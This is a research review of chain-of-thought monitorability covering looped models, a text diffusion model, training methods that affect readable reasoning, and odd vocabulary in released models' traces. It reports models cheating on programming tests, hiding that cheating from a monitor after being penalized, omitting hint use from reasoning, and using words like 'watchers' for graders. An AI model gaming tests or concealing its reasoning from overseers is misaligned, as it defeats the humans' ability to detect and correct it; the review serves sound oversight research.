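Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* by running the same Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. They used eight sets of questions, mostly from a collection called MonitorBench. In five sets, the user guessed the right answer. In the other three, the prompt contained a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the model had relied on the guess or condition. The researchers also ran stress tests, in which instructions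 discouraged the model from revealing this.

Their score is the monitor's sensitivity, corrected for right answers the model would have given anyway, as in Guan and colleagues' work. It doesn't account for false alarms.

In one stress test, going from four loops to eight lowered the score of the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. Scores on these three sets fell similarly in the other stress test. The remaining five sets showed no consistent decline.

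One logic puzzle asked which student had written which chapter of a philosophy book. With four loops, the model referred to the user's guess in 22 places in its chain of thought and treated it as the target. With six loops, it referred to the guess six times and mostly used it to check its own work. With eight loops, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess.

Shorter reasoning can't explain the decline. The smaller model's traces in this stress test grew from an average of 3,745 tokens at four loops to 4,177 at eight, and the larger model's stayed about the same length. These lengths are also evidence against the idea that extra loops reduce how much a model needs to write, at least in models this small. Ouro-1.4B still wrote more than 10,000 tokens per logic puzzle with eight loops.

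But accuracy barely changed either, rising by less than one percentage point in both models when averaged over the eight sets. The extra loops evidently added little useful reasoning, perhaps because the models normally use four. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen in a model that becomes much better at solving problems silently. The sets were also small, with only 50 logic puzzles, and the researchers kept only those where the guess had improved the model's results at all three depths.

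Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without a stress test, it had the highest average score, 81.4%, while the others scored between 67.2% and 76.9%. In one stress test, it scored 78.8% and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. The researchers found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable.

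This comparison is limited because the models had different training, which could hide an effect of looping. Nanbeige also passes through its 22 layers only twice, whereas the decline in Ouro appeared between four loops and eight. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 experiment by Nick Kuhn and others, which found that, in one setting, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones.

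### Text diffusion

An ordinary model writes from left to right and can't change a token once it has written it. A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and improves all of them together. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined one that Google DeepMind had built from its ordinary Gemma 4 model. It works as follows:

1. The software fills a block of 256 positions, called the canvas, with random tokens.
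2. The model reads the prompt and the whole canvas, then gives each possible token a probability at each position.
3. The software keeps the tokens the model is most sure of and puts new random tokens in the other positions.
4. For each position, the software also passes on a vector that blends the possible tokens according to their probabilities. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the blend is 0.6 times the vector for "8" plus 0.4 times the vector for "9".
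5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until its predictions settle, usually after 12 to 16 rounds and at most after 48.

For a longer text, the software adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas. The reader gets a complete chain of thought in ordinary language but doesn't see the earlier drafts or the blended vectors.

To estimate how much reasoning could happen out of sight, the researchers calculated the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest series of operations between one readable point and the next. If only the final text counts as readable, DiffusionGemma with 48 rounds has a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the corresponding Gemma model's 21,235. If the information passed between rounds also counts as readable, DiffusionGemma's depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's.

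The answer therefore depends on whether a person could read what passes between rounds. The researchers first limited the blended vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of maths, science and programming, so it evidently didn't need the information in less likely tokens. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 real user prompts. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, so most of the hidden material consists of guesses about the final text.

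Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the other tokens might still carry reasoning that the final text leaves out. They found an example when they asked the model to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text left out a digit that the answer depended on.

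The order of the text can also be misleading. The researchers asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. The draft answer was 9 after four rounds, but over the next three the model filled in more of the reasoning further down the canvas and corrected the answer to 8. Unlike an ordinary model, a diffusion model can base its answer on reasoning that appears after it in the text, so anyone who wants to know what produced the answer has to look at the drafts.

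Engels and colleagues also ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability evaluations and found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma scored about the same. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which would normally make monitoring harder, so this result may slightly understate how readable its reasoning is. But the comparison includes no outcome-property evaluations, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only available set.

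The evaluations also required reasoning that filled many canvases. The model writes the canvases in order and can't revise a finished one, so over a long text it behaves much like an ordinary model. Reasoning that fits within a single canvas could be less monitorable, and a future model with a larger canvas could do more of its reasoning within one. Giving the monitor every draft would help but would make monitoring much more expensive.

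### How far results from small models carry

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones people rely on. DiffusionGemma, the largest, has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. The models with continuous thoughts had at most 8 billion parameters and used a few vectors to solve short problems.

Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learn from written solutions, which probably makes their vectors easier to interpret because researchers know roughly which steps to look for. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would reward any vectors that led to a right answer, whether or not they resembled written steps. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether hint use would still be detectable after such training. DiffusionGemma's design keeps its blended vectors close to those of real words, and Engels and colleagues expect that a different design or a large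 amount of outcome-based training could make the vectors much harder to read.

The behaviour in these tests was also simple. Copying an answer from the prompt takes no planning, and one internal state just before the answer may be enough to detect it. If a model sabotaged a project over several days, its reasoning might be spread across thousands of vectors, and there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on copied answers to detect it. Models with one billion parameters can't do anything this complicated, so testing them can't show whether a monitor would catch it.

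More capable models may also need less text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower monitorability in more capable models, including ordinary ones. A large looped model could therefore be harder to monitor than Ouro even if looping itself had no effect. An experimenter would need to compare it with an ordinary model of equal ability to separate the effect of looping from that of capability.

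Engels and colleagues propose tests that don't require a larger model. One is to repeat the monitorability evaluations on problems short enough to fit in one canvas. Another is to train DiffusionGemma to plan in its drafts but keep the plan out of the final text, then check whether a monitor that reads the drafts can find the plan.

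## Training models to keep their reasoning readable

A model's reasoning can become hard to read even when it is all in text, because outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards right answers however the model reaches them. Developers have tried to keep the text readable by rewarding the model for using one language, giving it example traces in clear prose, and rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check. They also penalize long traces, mainly to save money. All of these methods influence what the model writes in its trace, and some kinds of training pressure can teach a model to leave out what an overseer most needs to see.

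### What outcome-based training rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a nearly pure case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, programming and logic problems, with 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

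advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and four get the right answer. The correctness reward then has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the whole of a right attempt more likely, including the arithmetic and any switch to Chinese halfway through.

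DeepSeek did not constrain R1-Zero's reasoning because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its traces, which suggests it was checking its work more. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

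Reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces harder to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues expect this training to strengthen reasoning in human language as long as reasoning that way helps the model most.

### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek made two changes for R1, the model it built after R1-Zero. It began with thousands of example traces in a conversational style. Some came from R1-Zero itself, and human annotators corrected them, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek then added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement learning:

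language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace with 180 words in the target language earns 0.9, which is added to the rewards for accuracy and format.

DeepSeek tested whether the language reward hurts performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's traces gradually mixed languages more. The reward kept them consistent, with about the same performance on maths and slightly worse performance on programming. The model had started from the same kind of example traces as R1, so clear examples were evidently not enough to prevent mixing once reinforcement learning began.

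This drop in performance is much smaller than the one researchers found when they prompted models to reason in languages the models handled badly. But DeepSeek tested just one small model, and the experiment shows only that the words stayed in one language.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward readability more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get grade-school maths problems right. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier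 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did.

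The sneaky prover's solutions became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

People could check the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately after this training as before it, and the prover solved many more problems. But its accuracy rose only half as much as when OpenAI trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

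The method also depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues tested only grade-school maths, where the answers are known, so their results are weak evidence of how large the tax would be for a current model on harder problems.

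They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second could rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, an older open model. The first model got 57.0% of the problems right and the second 56.9%, so rewriting lost almost no accuracy. Their version of the original method scored 22.3%, though they note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

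A translation shows that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its answer matches the solver's, but that doesn't test whether it matches the solver's reasoning. If the solver had copied its answer from a hint, the translator could still write a valid derivation, and a monitor that read only the translation would miss the copying.

### Penalizing length

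Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of training models to write shorter traces, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit, so a model that has not finished by then gets no reward. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any difference from it:

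reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus α × |target length − actual length|

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The third method rewards a correct attempt for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The researchers measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's other answers. For example, the observer, itself a language model, sees the first model's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about a similar patient, with and without the trace. The score is:

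gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises the observer's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%.

Training for shorter traces significantly reduced this gain in 11 of 15 settings. Training Olmo3-7B with target lengths shortened its traces by about 70% and reduced the gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But rewarding Qwen3-8B for traces shorter than those in its other attempts shortened its traces by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

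Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else, and its traces listed glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half of attempts for patients with borderline glucose, and a quarter for patients with normal levels. The traces still listed borderline glucose as the main risk factor. An observer could not have predicted such erratic answers from any trace, so the lower score only partly reflects less informative traces.

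The shortened traces mostly remained monitorable, except after very heavy compression. To test this, the researchers put a user's opinions or a misleading claim about other doctors' views into the prompt, and a monitor checked whether the trace revealed the influence. Monitorability depended on how much shorter a model's traces had become rather than on their absolute length. It probably declined less than faithfulness because a model can acknowledge a user's opinion in one sentence, while explaining a diagnosis may take many.

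### Penalizing bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effects of a reward that targets what a model reveals about its intentions. Language rewards and length limits are not aimed at this.

Reading a model's reasoning can help catch cheating. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models, the model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of two widespread kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor with access only to the actions.

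The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. In some runs, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and a monitor reading its reasoning did not flag it. The model trained this way cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without this condition. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The model's reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem and gave no sign that it was about to cheat.

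The researchers could see this only because they had a separate way of detecting the cheating. A developer without one would have seen fewer flags and might have concluded that the problem was solved. The danger is harder to notice because the penalty clearly helped early in training, which would encourage a developer to continue.

They also tried using the monitor as a filter, discarding flagged attempts from the model trained without the penalty and sampling new ones, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly in the penalized model but stayed low in the filtered one. Midway through training, however, the unpenalized model often failed to produce any attempt that passed the monitor.

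The cheating in this experiment was simple enough to need little written planning, and the monitor could not see the model's actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) nevertheless advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. If users need a more presentable version, a separate model can summarize the reasoning.

### When developers grade reasoning by accident

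Developers have sometimes failed to follow this advice. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the automated graders used to train some of its recent models had been able to read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw an early draft of the disclosure, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this affected 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

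OpenAI found no evidence of harm. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could read the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that these checks could miss a small effect on something rare. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked down only those, they would be penalizing about 15 in every million training attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

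OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than the accident affected in any released model, and the pressure did not change the properties OpenAI measured. This is good evidence about those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear after much less training.

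### Does the line between form and content hold?

These results suggest that developers should reward the form of the reasoning but not its content. Form is what software can check without understanding the trace, such as its language, length and tags, while content is what the trace claims or reveals. A reward for the trace's language is the same whether or not the trace reveals cheating, so it gives the model no direct incentive to hide cheating.

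The evidence fits this rule only loosely. Length penalties mostly left admissions in place, while a penalty for bad thoughts removed them, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of misbehaviour. Very heavy compression also made traces harder to monitor, even though the reward never depended on what they revealed. The prover-verifier game falls between the two categories because the verifier checked solutions for correctness, not misbehaviour. Kirchner and colleagues warned that training a chain of thought to be legible might still encourage a model to hide its intentions.

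Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it either. Korbak and colleagues warned that training on the final reply could also change the reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes another way this can happen. Safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking reply more likely, because the reply depends on the reasoning before it, and training would then reinforce both.

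A single model can also be rewarded for both the form and the content of its reasoning. R1's language reward concerned only form, and DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning. But the safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the reply, so finding few harmful thoughts in R1's traces is weaker evidence about the model than it would be without this training.

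Asking whether a model could get a higher reward by leaving out something an overseer wants to know may be more useful than asking whether the training targets form or content. A model has little to gain from such omissions under a language reward, but it can gain from them under a length penalty that leaves too little room to mention what matters.

### Training the answer to depend on the trace

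All the methods so far change what the model is rewarded for. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the reward for correct results but changes how the model learns from it. In this account, information should pass from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer. In an unfaithful model, information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer.

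They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with four ways of discouraging the shortcut:

- **Update mask:** when the software calculates how to change the model, the answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can draw on the prompt as usual, but training doesn't strengthen that connection.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
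- **FACT:** the software disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it becomes less useful.

In the first experiment, a one-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint, which gave it about 75% accuracy, but its traces rarely contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear much more often. This measure is imperfect because a model that works out the right answer will also write the hinted number whenever the hint is right.

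A perturbation test gives better evidence. The researchers changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. As ordinary training went on, the prompt increasingly affected the answer more than the trace did. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace mattered at least about as much as the prompt. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the hint was wrong.

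In the second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and could cheat by storing the expected test results. With every method, the smaller model learned to cheat, passing nearly all the tests it could see but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never showed the cheating code, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three methods made the code appear in the reasoning much more often, so a monitor would have had a better chance of catching it.

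The third experiment tested whether the benefit carries over when a 7-billion-parameter model is trained on maths problems without hints and then given wrong ones. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. But after CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly, while after ordinary training the share fell. The two masks needed too much computation to use on this model.

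Jia and colleagues also measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token, and calculated the share of that sensitivity that came from the trace:

trace share = total sensitivity to the trace / total sensitivity to the prompt, trace and answer

If the totals are 3 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 1 for the answer, the trace share is 0.6. Their methods generally raised this share. To check the measure, they compared two models that had changed their answers after a hint. The model that acknowledged the hint more often (89.4% of the time, versus 54.3%) also had the higher trace share. But even a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The results with hints and faulty programs are stronger evidence that the training worked.

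This training doesn't replace a language reward, because an answer can depend on a trace that a person can't read. It also didn't stop the models from cheating. But unlike penalizing bad thoughts, it doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating from a monitor, because no monitor affects the reward.

The table brings together the results above. A blank cell means that there was no result to report.

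| Constraint | Accuracy | Legibility | Faithfulness | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one language | Similar on maths, slightly lower on programming | Traces stay in one language | | |
| Example traces in clear prose | | Language mixing returns during reinforcement learning | | |
| Reward for being checkable by a weaker model | Half the gain of training for correctness alone | People check solutions about as well as before training | | |
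| Separate model that rewrites solutions | 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver | | | |
| Pressure to be shorter | | | Lower in 11 of 15 settings | Mostly unchanged, but worse after very heavy compression |
| Penalty for bad thoughts | More tasks solved honestly | | | Monitor misses almost all remaining cheating |
| Accidental grading of reasoning | | | | No loss found |
| Training through the trace (CoT Gradient) | Unchanged on maths without hints | | Answer depends more on the trace | Hint use and cheating more visible |

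## Released models whose reasoning text drifts from ordinary language

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early sign that outcome-based reinforcement learning can produce strange reasoning. Researchers have since found stranger text in publicly released models. Most leading developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders know the full reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) mainly through excerpts and word counts that researchers with special access have published.

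### Odd words and repeated phrases in o3

Some of o3's traces contain passages that a person can't follow. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), includes two examples. One reads in part "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In the other, the model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to fairly plain English. The odd vocabulary also extends beyond a few bad transcripts. On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary human writing.

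Other words look normal but have changed their meaning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks several words through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading it rather than to anything in the task. It also wrote "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". It generally used "Redwood" in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

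Words whose meaning has changed are a bigger problem for a monitor than nonsense is. "Illusions marinade" obviously makes no sense, but a reader could easily think "scoreboard" refers to a game when the model uses it for its own grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms.

### Foreign words in English reasoning

OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes pre-release results from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens in a near-final version of the model were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

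Counting scripts doesn't detect French or Spanish words, which use the same alphabet as English, so the real amount of mixing could be higher. But a foreign word that fits its sentence is much easier to deal with than "illusions marinade", since a translator or a multilingual monitor can read it.

Mixing also depends on the language of the question. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-preview, an open reasoning model from China, on a set of maths problems. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of those to English prompts. Some switches were stock phrases, such as "Final answer" in an otherwise Chinese response, and others came when the model was having difficulty. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy, so at least some mixing may be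 a habit that neither helps nor harms. These findings don't explain why the rate rose so much in GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI doesn't suggest a cause.

### Measuring illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compares 14 models. For the experiment on DeepSeek's R1, Jose collected three reasoning traces for each of 100 graduate-level science questions, with the answer options removed to make the questions harder. GPT-4o scored each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

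R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ often wrote illegible reasoning, with average scores of 4.59, 4.30 and 3.78. Their reasoning mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but their final responses were coherent. Claude models wrote notably more legible reasoning. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

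Jose also tested whether the models needed the illegible text. He cut off their traces where legibility fell below a threshold and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy dropped by 53%.

This shows that the models often hadn't settled on the right answer before their text became hard to read. But cutting off a trace can also remove ordinary reasoning that comes later, and it leaves the model fewer tokens to compute with. Zhao and colleagues found that cutting a readable trace can also lower accuracy sharply. To find out whether strange text matters more than ordinary text, an experimenter would need to cut readable traces at the same points and compare the drops in accuracy.

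Even a larger loss would not show that the strange words carry hidden meaning. They might give the model extra steps of computation, as filler tokens can, or the model might do badly without them because it was never trained to work without them. Replacing only the odd words, once with a plain paraphrase and once with neutral filler of the same length, would help separate these possibilities. If the paraphrase worked as well as the original and the filler didn't, the words' meaning would matter but not their strangeness.

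### The same model on a different host

R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it, and some run it badly. Jose's requests had gone to a company called Targon. In 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code but used another company, Novita:

| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
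| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% of his scored above 7. Both companies apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so compression doesn't explain the difference. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This suggests that Targon's copy was faulty and that its strange text wasn't an advanced form of reasoning, which should have made it more accurate than Novita's.

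Jose found this convincing and replied below the post that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the evidence didn't support some of his paper's claims. He added that GPT-4o had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was only hard to follow. Random sampling also matters, because he had seen fewer illegible traces at a low temperature, a setting that makes the software choose unlikely tokens less often.

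He still thinks illegible text helps models somewhat, even if plain text would help them more. He had generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions to look for a relationship between legibility and accuracy. He found very little relationship across all the questions, although on many individual questions legible traces were more accurate or less accurate than illegible ones.

The repeat experiment covered only R1. Jose suspects that his results for QwQ depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. Nobody can now compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, because it no longer offers R1. Hosting can't explain the oddities in o3 or GPT-5.3-Codex, because the researchers who reported them were working with the developer.

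### Six explanations

1a3orn's essay lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and suggests what an experimenter should see if each is right:

| Explanation | What the strange text is | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New language | A more efficient way to think | Removing it hurts accuracy a lot, and its word frequencies resemble those of human languages |
| Spandrels | A useless by-product of training | Removing it hurts little or not at all |
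| Context refresh | Filler that helps the model break out of a rut | It comes in large blocks, and removing it hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | An attempt to hide thoughts from overseers | It is more common when the model expects someone to check |
| Natural drift | Random change, as in an isolated human population | Penalizing it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Interference between two learned behaviours | It appears on unusual questions and does not increase much during training |

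"Spandrel" is a term from evolutionary biology for a trait that exists only as a side effect. The idea fits how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. If a model happens to repeat a word after a piece of good reasoning and then gets the answer right, training will reinforce both the reasoning and the repetition.

Word counts give some evidence against deliberate obfuscation. o3 used "marinade" somewhat less often in tests of its alignment, at 6,943 times the word's normal rate, than on science questions. If it used the word to hide its thoughts, it should have done so most in the alignment tests, where a person might well be checking. This is only one word, though, and the pattern could be different for "watchers".

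1a3orn thinks natural drift can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding a model for using one language lowers its performance somewhat. In DeepSeek's experiment, performance fell only in programming, and only slightly, so drift could still account for most of the language mixing in that model. The loops are the hardest passages to explain as a new language, since an efficient language would hardly need the same word ten times in a row. The transcript in which o3 wrote that it was going insane looks more like context refresh, because the model then wrote "Let's step back" and tried again.

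More than one explanation may be right, even for the same word. For example, a repetition could begin as an accident and persist because it sometimes helps the model start over.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree most about what would happen without any effort to keep reasoning readable. Some think outcome-based training changes the meanings of words by default, and that a model with clean traces probably had training pressure applied to them, deliberately or by accident. Others, including 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, think o3 is an outlier and that better training would have produced clearer and more useful text.

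The best evidence for drift by default is the change in o3's vocabulary, because it happened during training for capabilities alone. R1-Zero is a second example, from a different company. Meta's researchers described a third in a report on a programming model, quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. They wrote that gibberish usually became rarer early in reinforcement learning because it earned lower rewards, but could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded.

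Others reply that strange text like o3's can't be necessary for strong reasoning, because models from many developers now reason in something close to ordinary English, and several of them are more capable than o3. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 stays fluent through a long science problem, while o3 starts off odd but readable and soon writes phrases like "vantage parted illusions".

Believers in drift and sceptics disagree most about why Claude's reasoning traces are clean. Both accept that Anthropic trained earlier Claude models directly on their reasoning, then used traces from those models to prepare later ones for reinforcement learning. Believers conclude that the later models inherited the effects of that direct training, while sceptics conclude that a model that starts out reasoning clearly will keep doing so. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) gives the sceptics some support because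 it found that models inherit words like "wait" from earlier training rather than inventing them in reinforcement learning. But inheriting a common English word doesn't show that a model will keep using thousands of words with their usual meanings.

The claim that reasoning text drifts from ordinary language is also hard to test on released models. If strange traces count as evidence for drift and clean traces are attributed to developer intervention, no released model could count against the claim. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to check whether they intervened.

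Part of the disagreement may come from treating long repetitions and shifted word meanings as one problem. Researchers who have seen o3's traces from before its safety training report that the meanings had already shifted by then, but the long repetitions were much rarer. Later training may therefore have caused the repetitions, which would mean that training pressure can make reasoning harder to read. In that case, the sceptics could be right that the repetitions are useless residue, and their opponents could also be right that reinforcement learning had changed the vocabulary.

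### A proof and a small experiment

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approached the question mathematically. They define a model's drift as how far its output is from what people would write, averaged over questions x:

drift = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

P is the probability that a person would write the reasoning z and the answer y, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum runs over all possible pairs of z and y. They proved that drift has a fixed upper limit when a model learns by imitating example solutions, but no limit when training rewards only right answers. They also proved that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can get, and concluded that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get more capable models.

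The last step doesn't follow, because the definition counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose that people get a question right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 99% of the time, with reasoning worded just as a person would word it. Considering only whether the answer is right, the drift is:

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) = 1.18

If the model improves to 99.99% without changing its English, the figure rises to 3.01. A model can therefore "drift" without limit just by making fewer mistakes than people do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their proof holds even if the reasoning doesn't change. They argue that if people usually reason wrongly about a problem, a model that writes the same reasoning but reaches the right answer must mean something different by it. But the model could write correct reasoning in ordinary words, which people would understand even if they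 rarely came up with it.

In an experiment that is more informative about text, they trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on grade-school maths, either by imitation or by rewarding right answers. Other models then read part of each reasoning trace, without the question, and guessed what answer the trained model would give. For Llama and Gemma, the traces were harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

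Before training, Qwen could solve about 61% of the problems, while Llama could solve 8% and Gemma 3%. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour rather than draw on what it already does well. If they are right, drift should be worst on the hardest problems, where developers most need reinforcement learning.

However, only three models were tested, and the pattern depends on Qwen alone. After reward training, Llama reached just 23% accuracy and Gemma 12%, so most of their traces probably contained bad reasoning, which is hard to follow in any vocabulary. In one example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in meaning, but it could be an ordinary mistake. They did get the same result when they compared models of similar accuracy, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove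 it.

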